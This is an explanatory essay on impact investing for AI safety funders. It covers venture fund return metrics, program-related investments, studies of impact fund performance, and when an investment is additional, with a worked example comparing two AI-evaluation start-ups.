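# What AI safety funders can learn from impact investing in climate and global health

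## What is impact investing, and why do AI safety funders study it?

Impact investing means putting money into a company, fund or project to produce a measurable social or environmental benefit as well as a financial return. Examples range from a low-interest loan for a village clinic to shares in a battery maker. The Global Impact Investing Network, an industry body, put the market at $1.76 trillion in October 2026, according to *Impact Investing Is Growing. Where Do Smaller Investors Fit?* (StartingUpGood, 2026). Foundations and wealthy donors have used impact investing alongside grants in climate, health and poverty work for about two decades. Donors who fund AI safety, meaning work to reduce harm from AI systems, now face the same choice between giving and investing.

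The choice between a grant and an investment usually starts with the team seeking money. Suppose some researchers have built software that checks AI models for dangerous behaviour. They could set up a nonprofit and ask a foundation for a $5 million grant, or start a company and offer the foundation shares for the same amount. The foundation would not get the grant back. The shares might return nothing, $5 million or $50 million, and the foundation could give away whatever came back. A company can also raise money from ordinary investors and pay its staff partly in shares, which a nonprofit cannot do. But a company has to find customers, who may want something other than what makes AI safer. Owning shares would also give the foundation a financial interest in an industry on which it may want to give impartial advice.

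Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder, have used both grants and investments to fund AI developers. They gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, and in 2021 Moskovitz invested in a $124 million funding round at Anthropic, a rival AI developer. The grant gave them no stake in OpenAI, while the Anthropic stake was worth an estimated $500 million by late 2025. By then, the couple had moved that stake into a nonprofit vehicle so that any large gain would go back to philanthropy and to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The two cases show how much the financial results of a grant and an investment can differ, but OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the most successful start-ups in history, so they are poor evidence of what a typical AI safety company would return.

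### How a venture fund works

A young company with little revenue can rarely borrow, so it sells shares, often to a venture capital fund. The fund's investors, mostly pension funds, endowments and rich families, commit money to a firm of managers. The managers choose the companies, often sit on their boards, and sell the shares when another company buys the business or it lists on a stock exchange. A fund typically runs for ten years, with a possible extension. The managers make most new investments in the first half and spend the second half holding and selling the shares. They commonly charge about 2 percent of the fund each year and keep about 20 percent of the profit.

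Suppose a $100 million fund pays $20 million in fees over ten years and invests the other $80 million in twenty companies, $4 million in each. Twelve fail and return nothing. Five sell for what the fund paid, $20 million in all. Two sell for five times their cost and bring in $40 million. The fund's shares in the twentieth are worth $140 million. Before the managers take their cut of the profit, the investors have doubled their money. Without the twentieth company, they would have lost $40 million.

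Venture results are often this lopsided, so managers look for companies that could become enormous and tend to pass over those that could only grow to a modest size, however useful they might be. A safety company with a few dozen possible customers may be passed over for this reason.

Investors judge a fund by three numbers. Suppose, for simplicity, that they pay in the whole $100 million on the first day. By the end of year five, the fund has sold seven companies for $60 million and still holds the twentieth.

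The **multiple** is the money returned plus the estimated value of what the fund still holds, divided by the money invested: (60 + 140) / 100, or 2.0. The **cash multiple**, which the industry abbreviates to DPI, leaves out unsold holdings: 60 / 100, or 0.6. The **internal rate of return (IRR)** is the yearly discount rate at which all the cash flows sum to zero. If the investors count the $140 million estimate as though it were cash, the IRR at year five is the *r* that solves

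−100 + 200 / (1 + *r*)⁵ = 0,

which is 14.9 percent a year. Now let the fund run to year ten. In one version the last company sells for the full $140 million, and the equation becomes

−100 + 60 / (1 + *r*)⁵ + 140 / (1 + *r*)¹⁰ = 0.

In the other version the company collapses.

| | Multiple | Cash multiple | IRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year five, last company valued at $140m | 2.0 | 0.6 | 14.9% |
| Year ten, last company sold for $140m | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8.7% |
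| Year ten, last company worthless | 0.6 | 0.6 | −9.7% |

In the good ending, investors get every dollar the managers had forecast, but the IRR drops by more than a third because most of the money came five years later. In the bad ending, a fund that had reported 15 percent a year turns out to have lost 40 percent of its investors' money. The managers reported the year-five figures honestly in both cases, but those figures depended on an estimate of what the fund's companies were worth. For a company that nobody has yet bought, that estimate often comes from the price at its last funding round. The cash multiple is therefore the hardest number to inflate, but it stays low for years even in a good fund, so a low multiple doesn't show that a young impact fund is doing badly.

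### From grant to market-rate investment

Many deals fall between a gift and an ordinary investment. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *What is Impact Investing?* arranges them from most charitable to most financial. Low-interest loans and recoverable grants, which the recipient repays if the project succeeds, are near the charitable end. At the financial end, an investor buys shares in a listed company partly because of how it treats society.

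The important boundary on that line is the market rate. In a **concessionary investment**, the investor knowingly accepts an expected return below the market rate for that level of risk. Suppose ordinary investors would put $5 million into a company this risky only if they expected $12 million back in ten years, and a foundation invests while expecting $8 million. The foundation still expects a profit, but it is giving up $4 million in expected returns, which is its subsidy to the company. A market-rate investment includes no subsidy. The definition depends on what the investor expected at the start. Either kind of investment can lose everything or make a fortune, so you can't tell from the outcome alone which kind it was.

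Impact investors disagree about how much financial return they must give up to have a social impact. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Unpacking the Impact in Impact Investing* describes a worry that investors expect both social impact and market-rate returns when they may not be able to get both. Hillebrandt and Halstead conclude in *Donating effectively is usually better than Impact Investing* that a donation can do ten times as much good as an impact investment.

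US law adds a category of its own, the **program-related investment (PRI)**: a loan, equity stake or guarantee that a private foundation makes mainly for a charitable purpose. Godeke and Briaud (2020), in *Impact Investing Handbook*, trace it to the Tax Reform Act of 1969. A foundation that invests in a way that jeopardises its charitable purpose owes an excise tax of 10 percent of the amount invested, as the IRS's *IRC Section 4944(c)* explains, and PRIs are exempt from it. To qualify, an investment must pass three tests, which the US tax authority, the IRS, lists:

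1. Its primary purpose is to accomplish one or more of the foundation's exempt (broadly, charitable) purposes.
2. Producing income or a gain in value is not a significant purpose.
3. Influencing legislation or taking part in political campaigns is not a purpose.

Applying the second test requires working out a foundation's actual purposes. One factor the IRS considers is whether investors interested only in profit would be likely to make the same investment on the same terms. The Council on Foundations' *Examples of Permissible and Impermissible Program-Related Investments* includes a simple case that passes. A foundation lends below the market rate to a small business in a run-down urban area because it wants to help disadvantaged minorities develop economically. The owners belong to such a minority, and the business cannot get an affordable loan from conventional lenders.

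Foundations can make PRIs by buying shares in for-profit companies as well as by lending. Neither a potentially high return nor a large incidental gain disqualifies the investment by itself. But Adler & Colvin's *Legal Explanation of Program Related Investments* points out that a PRI is legally closer to a grant than to the rest of a foundation's portfolio. The usual standards of prudent investing do not apply to it.

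If ordinary venture funds are competing to buy the safety team's $5 million of shares at the same price, the foundation will find it harder to argue that profit was not a significant purpose. The PRI is easy to defend if no profit-seeking investor will invest in the company, but the money is then less likely to come back. The tests apply to private foundations, not to donors investing personal money. They concern the foundation's reasons for investing rather than additionality, which is the part of an outcome that would not have occurred without the investor.

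Much of the evidence that AI safety funders can learn from comes from three organisations. Acumen is a nonprofit that invests donated money in companies serving poor people. Breakthrough Energy Ventures is a fund that Bill Gates and other wealthy investors started in 2016 to back climate technology companies. The Gates Foundation's investment arm, the Strategic Investment Fund, has invested in more than 90 companies to advance the foundation's health, development and education programmes, and its programme-related investments (PRIs) are usually $5 million or more, according to the foundation's *FAQ*.

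### Why the question has become pressing

AI safety has been a small field for donors. They gave it around $9 million in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The guide's best guess is that all philanthropic funding of the field up to mid-2026 came to less than $5 billion. This guess is based largely on one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which distributes most of Tuna and Moskovitz's money and is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours. Coefficient had given a little over $6 billion by then, more than half of it to other causes, and had supplied well over half of AI safety funding through 2024. Those figures are loose enough to allow a total nearer $6 billion, so the estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

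Annual funding for AI safety is rising steeply. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform, covers thirteen funders and was last updated on 1 November. Its figures add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. After Coefficient, the largest expected givers in 2026 are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, at $250 million, and the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, at $200 million. The totals count some money twice because funders give through one another,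 and several of the 2026 figures are targets or estimates. Even after a generous discount for both, giving in 2026 would be more than double the 2025 level.

Much larger sums may come from shares in AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* values the pledges at about $38 billion, based on the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimates that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together give $37–100 billion a year across all causes once both companies have gone public. AI safety would need 5 percent of the high figure, or about 14 percent of the low one, to receive $5 billion a year, which is as much as 80,000 Hours' upper estimate for the field's entire history.

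None of this money is certain. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) observed that the wave depends on two stock-market listings. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) treats the forecast as a funnel in which owners must be able to sell their shares, then pay out the proceeds, and then choose AI safety over other causes. Other causes are strong competitors. On 30 November 2026, Coefficient and Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, committed a further $3.5 billion to global health for 2027 and 2028. The announcement, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026), gives expected growth in philanthropy as a reason to spend sooner.

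Funders also struggle to place the money they already have. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker there would probably give out more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire this money would usually go unspent for another year. Grantmaking also draws criticism from within the field. In notes for a talk, Manifund (2025) complained that funders base grants on what a project costs rather than what it is worth, attach restrictions, and take too long.

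More AI safety teams are choosing to set up as companies. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026) counts 20 investment deals worth about $369 million in 2024 and 25 worth about $626 million in 2025. The firm sells market reports, so its totals deserve some caution. By its count, the median deal fell from $18 million to $9 million while the average rose, so a few big rounds account for the growth.

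Philanthropic funders are following these teams. Manifund lists Halcyon Futures, an incubator that makes venture investments of up to $5 million and sometimes much more; Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that makes grants and invests in companies; and BlueDot Impact, a training organisation whose seed grants can sometimes go to for-profits. Good Ventures was investing in companies before this. In 2021, for example, it backed Kainomyx, which develops malaria drugs.

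On 22 October 2026, Coefficient Giving said it would invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies and, as standard practice, immediately donate any resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets, so that it keeps no financial interest in the companies. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), some of the most important safety work happens at for-profit firms, and giving the shares away keeps the funder's AI policy work credibly independent. Manifund reports that Coefficient expects to have put hundreds of millions of dollars into such companies by the end of 2027. Any profit from these investments buys bed nets and none returns to AI safety, so a $5 million investment costs the AI safety budget exactly as much as a $5 million grant. The case for making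 the investment therefore has to rest on what the company does with the money.

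## Do impact funds earn less than ordinary venture funds?

Impact funds have earned less on average than ordinary venture funds, by 4.7 percentage points a year according to the best available estimate. They also carried less stock-market risk, which may account for much of the gap. The data are thin, so the true figure could be far smaller or far larger. The gap matters less to Coefficient Giving, which donates its shares, than to a funder that hopes to get $5 million back from one safety company and invest it in the next.

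### The 4.7-point gap

*Impact investing* (Barber, Morse and Yasuda, 2021) compared 159 impact funds with 4,500 traditional ones, all launched between 1995 and 2014. The data came from Preqin, a commercial database of private funds, and included growth equity (stakes in more established private companies) as well as venture capital.

The researchers drew up a list of 323 candidate impact funds from news searches, four existing lists of impact funds and managers, and funds that concentrated on very poor countries. They read each fund's description and dropped 146 that did not state a social or environmental aim alongside a financial one. They excluded another 18 that fell outside the dates or lacked information about their investors. The remaining funds varied widely. One builds care homes for the elderly, and another backs companies in neglected parts of north Texas. About 43 percent aimed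 to reduce poverty and 28 percent to help the environment. Only 6 percent focused on information technology, compared with 45 percent of the traditional funds, so the impact funds' results mostly don't reflect investments in software companies.

The impact funds that reported an IRR averaged 3.7 percent a year, and the traditional funds 11.6 percent. That 7.9-point difference isn't a fair comparison, because many traditional funds were riding the internet boom. Twenty-two of those launched in the late 1990s earned more than 100 percent a year, and only 14 impact funds date from that time. Barber and colleagues therefore fitted a regression to the 1,252 funds with enough data:

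IRR = *a* + *b* × (1 if an impact fund, 0 if not) + controls + error.

With controls for the fund's launch year, size, region, industry and place in its manager's series of funds, *b* is −4.7 points, with a standard error of 2.3 points and a 95 percent confidence interval from about −9.2 to −0.2. Impact funds probably did worse, but the 4.7-point estimate is imprecise. Finer controls for year, region and industry gave gaps between 4.7 and 5.4 points, and the reported results for funds launched from 2000 onwards are similar.

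A few spectacular internet-era venture funds do not explain the whole difference, because impact funds also trail when funds are ranked, which limits the influence of extreme returns. The median impact fund was at the 28th percentile among funds from the same year and region. On average, impact funds ranked 15 percentile points below traditional funds, or about 9 points below after the full set of controls.

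### What the gap does to a dollar

A dollar invested at 12 percent a year would grow to $3.11 in ten years. At 7.3 percent, which is 4.7 points less, it would grow to $2.02, so a funder would have about a third less to give away.

An investor's money earns the fund's IRR only while it is in the fund. Managers call for the money in instalments over several years and pay it back whenever they sell a company. If each dollar stays in for five years, it comes back as $1.76 at 12 percent and $1.42 at 7.3 percent, a difference of 34 cents. In the regression with the 4.7-point gap, impact funds' multiples were lower by a similar amount, 0.36, or 36 cents per dollar invested. To end up with the full $3.11, the investor would have to immediately reinvest every payout at 12 percent.

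For the same reason, a fund can have a high IRR but make a small profit. A fund that turns $1 into $1.30 in one year has an IRR of 30 percent. One that turns $1 into $3 in ten years has an IRR of 11.6 percent, but most foundations would prefer it because the profit is larger.

### Did investors know they would earn less?

Investors who earned a low return may have expected a higher one. To find out whether they had accepted the low return in advance, Barber and colleagues examined the choices investors made while the funds were still raising money.

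Economists use a similar method for houses. If buyers regularly choose a house with a porch over a cheaper but otherwise identical one, economists can infer what the porch is worth to them. Likewise, the expected return that investors give up to choose an impact fund indicates what its social aim is worth to them.

The authors paired every fund that closed in a given year with every investor active that year, which produced about three million pairs, and recorded whether the investor bought in. Next they estimated what return an investor could have expected from each fund at the time, mainly from how the manager's earlier funds had done. They expressed it as a rank from 0 to 1 among funds of the same year and region. Then they fitted a model of the odds of investing:

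log-odds of investing = 3.354 × expected rank + 0.591 × (1 if an impact fund) + other characteristics.

Both numbers are positive, so investors liked higher expected returns and also liked impact funds. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.591 / 3.354 = 0.18, which means investors valued a fund's social aim as much as a rise of about 18 percentile points in its expected rank. The average investor would have been equally keen on an impact fund expected to finish at the 41st percentile and an ordinary fund expected to finish at the 59th. Historically, that difference in rank corresponds to 3.7 percentage points of IRR. Allowing different types of investor to form different expectations lowered the estimate to 13 percentile points, or 2.5 percentage points of IRR.

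The weakest part of the estimate is the expected return, which nobody observed and the authors had to forecast. If the forecasts are noisy, investors will seem to care less about returns than they do, and the estimate of what they would pay for impact will be too high. The authors corrected for this by pulling their forecasts towards the average. They also considered whether investors had wrongly believed that impact funds would do as well as other funds. Investors who already owned impact funds were much more likely to buy another, which the authors take as evidence that these investors valued impact rather than misjudged the returns. I'd be cautious about that test, because a venture fund takes most of a decade to show its results, and many repeat buyers would not yet have known how their first fund had done.

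### Who accepts less

The average conceals large differences between investors.

| Type of investor | Return given up for an impact fund |
|---|---|
| Development organisations, banks and insurers, public pension funds | 2.5 to 6.2 points a year |
| Foundations | A little, in some versions of the model |
| Endowments, corporations, private pension funds, wealth managers | None that the authors could detect |

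Development organisations, which are mostly public bodies, accept lower returns because their job is to invest in ways that help poorer regions. Commercial banks accept them because a US law, the Community Reinvestment Act, requires banks to serve poorer communities in their area, and public pension funds do so because they face political pressure to support local jobs. Investors under this kind of pressure strongly preferred impact funds that worked in their own region. By contrast, US law lets private pension funds consider social benefits only if they expect the same return for the same risk. Legal limits of this sort reduce the return that investors would give up by 4.2 to 6.7 percentage points.

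Investors therefore accept lower returns partly to obey rules or please politicians, and Barber and colleagues do not try to separate those motives from a real preference for doing good. An AI safety fund would struggle to attract money invested to comply with the Community Reinvestment Act, because the Act concerns poor neighbourhoods.

The weak result for foundations is more surprising. The paper suggests that US foundations feared losing their tax exemption if an investment didn't qualify as a program-related investment (PRI). The data also cover only stakes in funds, so they leave out the low-interest loans that foundations more often use for PRIs.

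Investors gave up 3.0 to 4.7 percentage points of return for funds focused on the environment, poverty, or businesses run by women and minorities. They gave up nothing measurable for funds that financed small businesses in general. The samples are small, but the pattern is consistent with investors accepting lower returns in exchange for benefits the market would not otherwise supply. AI safety might be one of these benefits.

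This makes capital cheaper for the companies. By the paper's rough calculation, a company backed by an impact fund can return 29 to 43 cents less per dollar invested, before fees, than one backed by a traditional fund.

### Adjusting for market risk

Comparing IRRs ignores risk, and venture funds carry a lot of it. The usual measure is **beta**, which describes how strongly an investment moves with the stock market. If the market rises by 10 percent, an investment with a beta of 1 tends to rise by 10 percent and one with a beta of 2 by 20 percent. Both fall in the same proportions. An investor can get a beta of 2 without any venture fund by borrowing money and buying twice as much of a stock index, so a fund deserves credit only for what it earns beyond that. The standard formula for the return an investor should demand is

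required return = safe rate + beta × (market return − safe rate).

Suppose the safe rate is 2 percent and the stock market returns 10 percent. A venture fund with a beta of 2 should return 18 percent, so if it returns 12 percent, it falls 6 points short. An impact fund with a beta of 1.4 should return 13.2 percent, so if it returns 7.3 percent, it falls 5.9 points short. The impact fund earned 4.7 points less than the venture fund but did no worse after adjusting for risk.

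*The risk and return of impact investing funds* (Jeffers, Lyu and Posenau, 2024) tested whether something like this had happened. Estimating beta for a fund that nobody trades requires the dates and amounts of its payments, which the earlier study lacked. The paper used these records for 94 funds, 48 of which had shared their financial statements with a university research group and 46 of which were in the Preqin database. It included only funds that aimed for market-rate returns.

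They compared these funds with US venture funds and with a second group of funds, each matched to an impact fund by type, launch year and, as closely as possible, size. For every fund, they calculated what an investor would have earned by putting the same money into the stock market on the same dates. The figures below come from the working paper of the same name, Jeffers, Lyu and Posenau (2022), which follows the funds' payments up to 2017.

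| | Shortfall against the stock market per $1, assuming a beta of 1 | Shortfall after adjusting for beta |
|---|---|---|
| Impact funds | $0.20 | $0.45 |
| US venture funds | $0.13 | $0.44 |
| Matched funds | $0.03 | $0.31 |

These figures measure how far funds fell short of shares, so a fund could make a profit and still show a shortfall. The adjustment makes every group look worse because all of them had betas above 1 during years when the market rose strongly. It affects venture funds most because Jeffers and colleagues put their beta at about 2, and that of impact funds somewhere above 1 but clearly lower.

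After the adjustment, impact funds and venture funds perform equally well. Impact funds still trail their matched funds by 14 cents, but the difference could be due to chance. Weighting the funds by size compares the average dollar rather than the average fund. On that basis, impact funds are 15 cents ahead of venture funds and 5 cents ahead of the matched funds, though the 5-cent difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

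The published version extends the payment data to 2021, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Private market impact fund performance akin to venture capital*. Impact funds trail the public market, according to the paper's abstract, "though not necessarily more so than comparable strategies". That caution is right, because a study of 94 funds could easily miss a real difference of several cents on the dollar.

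The two papers' findings conflict less than they appear to. Even in the second paper, impact funds earned less before adjusting for risk, as *Impact IRR* (2025) notes in its review of the research. Impact funds seem to have had both lower returns and less exposure to the stock market. The samples also differ, because Barber and colleagues included any fund that stated both financial and impact aims, while Jeffers and colleagues included only funds seeking a market-rate return.

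The value of the lower beta depends on what else the investor owns. It helps a foundation whose endowment is mostly in ordinary shares. A donor whose wealth is in Anthropic stock may not get the same benefit from investing in an AI safety company, because the company's value will probably rise and fall with the AI industry. The low beta of past funds that backed farms and small lenders is therefore of little use in predicting that donor's risk.

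### Sixty years of investing in poorer countries

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, has a much longer record. Under its charter, it must seek market-rate returns where private capital is scarce. *Long-Run Returns to Private Equity in Emerging Markets* (Cole, Melecky and colleagues, 2026) uses payment data for all 2,509 equity investments the IFC made from 1961 to June 2019, including those that failed completely.

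The IFC's portfolio produced $1.15 for every dollar that the same money would have produced in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. That overstates what a fee-paying investor would have earned, because most of the portfolio consists of direct stakes in companies, on which the IFC paid no fund manager. Subtracting a typical manager's fees lowers the figure for the direct stakes to $0.97. The IFC's investments through outside funds, where it did pay fees, produced $0.96. Over six decades, then, an investor paying normal fees would have done about as well as in US shares. The $0.96 is within the range that earlier research found for US venture and buyout funds.

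Investments made since 2010 have done worse. They had produced only $0.70 for each dollar the S&P 500 would have returned, with an IRR of 3.6 percent. Much of the gap reflects an exceptional decade for US shares, since the figure is $0.98 against an index of emerging-market shares. The recent results also rest heavily on estimates, because the IFC had fully exited only a third of its direct stakes from those years and 7 percent of its fund stakes.

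Cole and colleagues found that returns were higher in countries with shallow banking systems and tight controls on foreign capital, and fell as those countries opened up. This suggests that the IFC did well partly because few others could or would invest. Investors in a San Francisco AI safety start-up face nearly the opposite conditions. The IFC's links to the World Bank may also give it some protection from hostile governments, and Cole and colleagues say their results may be an upper limit on what other investors could achieve. Three of the four authors work for the World Bank Group.

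### Problems with the data

The IFC study is unusual in covering every investment. Private funds generally don't have to publish their returns, so most databases depend partly on what managers and investors choose to disclose. If five funds earn 10 percent a year and five lose 5 percent, the true average is 2.5 percent. If three of the losing funds never report, the reported average is 5.7 percent.

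This bias inflates returns for both kinds of fund, so its effect on the gap between them is hard to predict. In the data that Barber and colleagues used, 48 percent of impact funds had an IRR on record, against 27 percent of traditional funds. If the funds without one mostly performed poorly, the traditional average is inflated more and the real gap is smaller. Their result held up when they checked it using public pension funds, which often have to disclose their returns. But Jeffers and colleagues found that venture funds looked slightly worse in Preqin than in Burgiss, a database less likely to lose track of failed funds. That would make the real gap larger.

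Self-selection is a more serious problem for the main claim that impact funds do better. An opinion article in the magazine *Institutional Investor* used PitchBook, another commercial database, to compare impact funds with other funds launched in the same year. The impact funds did better in five of seven launch years, according to a summary by FaithInvest, a membership body for religious investors. But the article counted a fund as an impact fund if its manager belonged to one of two industry associations, and managers whose funds have failed are less likely to be members. One author also ran an impact investment firm that was raising money at the time, and the article conceded that there was not enough data to settle the matter. It is weak evidence compared with the two academic papers.

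Unsold holdings affect nearly all of these figures. Barber and colleagues used the last reported return for funds that had not sold all their holdings, and Jeffers and colleagues counted the last reported value of a fund's holdings as if it were cash. Both methods are standard, but they make the results depend partly on the managers' own valuations.

The same difficulty undermined the best-known industry benchmark. In 2015 the investment adviser Cambridge Associates and the Global Impact Investing Network published returns for 51 impact funds, which had earned 6.9 percent a year, against 8.1 percent for comparable conventional funds. New Private Markets, a trade publication, reports that many of the funds had not yet sold all their companies, about half had less than $50 million, and some invested in emerging markets. The gap of 1.2 points could easily come from differences in size or geography.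 Returns in later editions were no more encouraging. Impact funds raised between 2005 and 2020 had an internal rate of return of 5.4 percent after fees.

Cambridge Associates has since dropped the benchmark. It now compares health technology and clean technology managers with others in the same field, whether or not they use the impact label. This is a better way to judge a manager, but it no longer measures how impact funds' returns differ from those of ordinary funds.

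Surveys don't make up for the missing data on returns. In the Global Impact Investing Network's 2020 survey, 67 percent of investors said they sought market-rate returns, and 89 percent of those said their investments were meeting or beating expectations. These performance ratings are investors' opinions of their own choices, often formed before the companies have been sold.

The last problem is that the other third of investors in that survey did not expect a market rate, and an average that mixes market-rate and concessionary funds may describe neither. Suppose ordinary funds earn 12 percent, half of impact funds aim for and earn the same, and the other half knowingly accept 2.6 percent. Impact funds then average 7.3 percent, which is 4.7 points below ordinary funds, even though half of them gave up nothing and the rest gave up 9.4 points. A safety funder therefore shouldn't subtract 4.7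 points from a particular fund's forecast. It would do better to ask the manager which kind of fund it is, and then compare the cash the fund has already paid out with that of ordinary funds of the same age, size and industry.

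## When does an investment make something happen that would not have happened anyway?

An investment changes what a company does if the company could not have raised the same money on the same terms elsewhere, or if the investor brings something besides money. Both are uncommon when many investors compete for the same shares, so a foundation that accepts a low return on those shares may not change what the company does.

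### The company's impact and the investor's

*How Investors Can (and Can't) Create Social Value* (Brest, Gilson and Wolfson, 2018) separates the good a company does from the good an investor does by funding it. Suppose a company runs clinics for poor patients. If the patients get healthier, the company has what the paper calls enterprise impact. Someone who invests in the company has an impact only if the investment has additionality, meaning that the clinics then treat more patients, or treat them better, than they would have with money from ordinary investors.

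An investor can own shares in an admirable company without affecting it. Someone who thinks mobile phones do a lot of good might help by funding a risky phone start-up in a poor country, but buying AT&T shares on the New York Stock Exchange won't connect any more customers, because the money goes to whoever sold the shares.

Buying shares could still help AT&T indirectly if it pushed up the price, since the company would then raise more from any new shares it sold. But suppose two companies have the same prospects, both trade at $100, and social investors bid one up to $110. Investors who care only about profit will sell the more expensive shares, borrowing them if they own none, and buy the cheaper ones until the prices match again. Brest and colleagues accept that social investors could overwhelm this trading if they had enough money, but cite an estimate that impact investors' assets are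 less than 0.1 percent of the value of public stock markets.

Few outsiders know much about private companies, their shares rarely change hands, and short-selling is almost unknown. So if a foundation overpays for a start-up's shares, other investors can't cancel the subsidy by selling until the price falls, as they can with a public company. But the investment may still have no effect if other investors are competing for the deal. If three venture funds have already offered a safety team $5 million at the same price, the foundation's $5 million replaces theirs, and the team hires the same engineers.

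### What an investor can add

An investor can most reliably change the outcome by offering a company better terms than profit-seeking investors will. A foundation can pay more for shares, charge less interest on a loan, or wait longer for its money. The company then gets capital it could not otherwise have had, or gets it more cheaply. But the subsidy may only enrich the company's other shareholders, or it may distort the market and hurt the people it was meant to help.

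An investor who expects a full market return can also fund something that would otherwise go unfunded, if they know something other investors don't. A person who has spent years testing AI models might see that a product works while general venture funds think it too risky. Brest and colleagues accept this possibility but doubt most claims of it, because every venture fund is looking for the same kind of knowledge. *When Can Impact Investing Create Real Impact?*, by Brest and Born, also concludes that investors achieve both impact and market returns much less often than the field's boosters suggest.

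Fund managers' incentives make it harder still for an investment to achieve something that would not have happened anyway. A manager who finds a rare company that is both profitable and socially useful will usually save it for the fund's own investors, whereas a foundation would be happy to tell everyone. If there are too few such companies, the manager will probably sacrifice the social goal, because investors can measure it less easily than profit. Brest and colleagues point to a $2 billion fund that the private equity firm TPG announced with the singer Bono, which had a social purpose but based its managers' pay only on financial results.

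In reply to an earlier version of the essay, Nancy Pfund and Lisa Alexander wrote that top returns and social benefits don't have to conflict. That may be true of a company, but it does little to show that a particular investor mattered, because other investors are most likely to fund companies that are both very profitable and very useful.

Investors can also advise a company's managers, introduce customers or help it raise more money. Ordinary venture funds do this too, so a foundation's help makes a difference only to the extent that it is better than what the displaced investor would have given.

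Shareholders can also influence a company's decisions. In 2017 a majority of voting shareholders at Occidental Petroleum asked for an annual report on how climate change would affect its business, the first such majority at a major US oil company. Supporters won over large fund managers by arguing that the report would help the company financially. An investor in a start-up can write conditions into the contract before investing. A safety funder might insist that the company publish its research, a condition that a venture fund would have little reason to request.

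In *Impact Investing and Worker Outcomes*, Lerner, Lithell and Phillips (2025) found evidence that companies with impact investors direct pay rises more towards minorities and rank-and-file workers, which may slow the companies' growth. The investors may have caused this difference, or they may have picked companies that were already inclined to do this.

Finally, an investment can act as a signal to others. The Gates Foundation invested in M-KOPA, which sells solar panels on credit, to show that such lending was safe enough for commercial banks. Selling shares in protest can also send a signal, but it seems to have little direct financial effect. A study cited by Brest and colleagues found that the boycott of apartheid South Africa barely moved the share prices of the companies it targeted, though it may have raised public awareness.

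### A formula and an example

Brest and colleagues' test for a concessionary investment is whether the investor values the extra social benefit at least as much as the return it gives up. Since the investor can rarely be sure that its money will make the difference, the test needs a probability:

net benefit = chance that the money was decisive × value of what it enabled − return forgone.

All amounts are in today's dollars. The value is what the foundation would have to spend on its usual grants to do as much good, after allowing for the chance that the company fails. If the money only lets the company start a year sooner, the value includes only the benefit of that one-year head start. The return forgone is the price the foundation pays minus what an ordinary investor would pay for the same shares.

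Suppose a foundation can invest $5 million in one of two companies that check AI models for dangerous behaviour. The foundation thinks either company's product will do as much good as $30 million in grants if it works.

The first company has a 60 percent chance of success. Three venture funds want the same shares at the same price, and the foundation sees only a 2 percent chance that the deal would fall through without its money. The second company has a 15 percent chance of success. Ordinary investors would pay only $3 million for its shares, which is too little to build the product. The foundation thinks that if it doesn't invest, there is an 80 percent chance that the company will shut down and a 20 percent chance that another donor will step in.

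| | Likely winner | Doubtful company |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the product works | 60% | 15% |
| Expected value of the company's work | $18m | $4.5m |
| Chance that the money is decisive | 2% | 80% |
| Expected benefit of investing | $0.36m | $3.6m |
| Return forgone | $0 | $2m |
| Net benefit | $0.36m | $1.6m |

The doubtful company is more than four times as good a use of charitable money, even though it will probably fail and the foundation expects to lose money on it. A foundation that judged its investments by how many companies succeeded would choose the wrong one.

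A $5 million grant to the doubtful company would produce the same $3.6 million benefit, for a net loss of $1.4 million. Investing is better because the foundation gets shares worth $3 million. Coefficient Giving gives its shares away to pay for bed nets, so it can justify the investment only if it counts the good the nets do as well as the safety work.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 80 percent chance that the investment is decisive. If the chance were below about 44 percent, the foundation would do more good by keeping its money for grants. At 40 percent, for example, the expected benefit would be $1.8 million. Founders have a reason to tell a foundation that nobody else will fund them, so the foundation should ask which investors they approached and what those investors offered.

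### How often is the money decisive?

Nobody can observe what a company would have done without an investor, so researchers have to infer it. The largest attempt, *What Do Impact Investors Do Differently?* (Cole, Jeng and colleagues, 2023), found that impact investors were more likely than traditional ones to back companies in disadvantaged areas and new industries, and were more patient and tolerant of risk. But it found "limited support" for the idea that they fund companies that could not have attracted ordinary private money.

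Rittenberg's review for SSTI, a US organisation with several members among the investors in the data, describes how the researchers reached this conclusion. They studied 277 impact investors, about 6,100 companies that had taken money from at least one of them, and roughly 205,000 companies that had taken money only from traditional investors. They assumed that if a traditional investor joined a funding round, the company did not need the impact investor, because another traditional investor could have taken its place. Traditional investors had joined 60 percent of the rounds, and only about 7 percent of impact investors had never invested alongside them. The researchers then used data on who invests with whom to identify some occasional co-investors that behave unlike traditional funds, which raised the share of impact investors they judged additional to about 12 percent.

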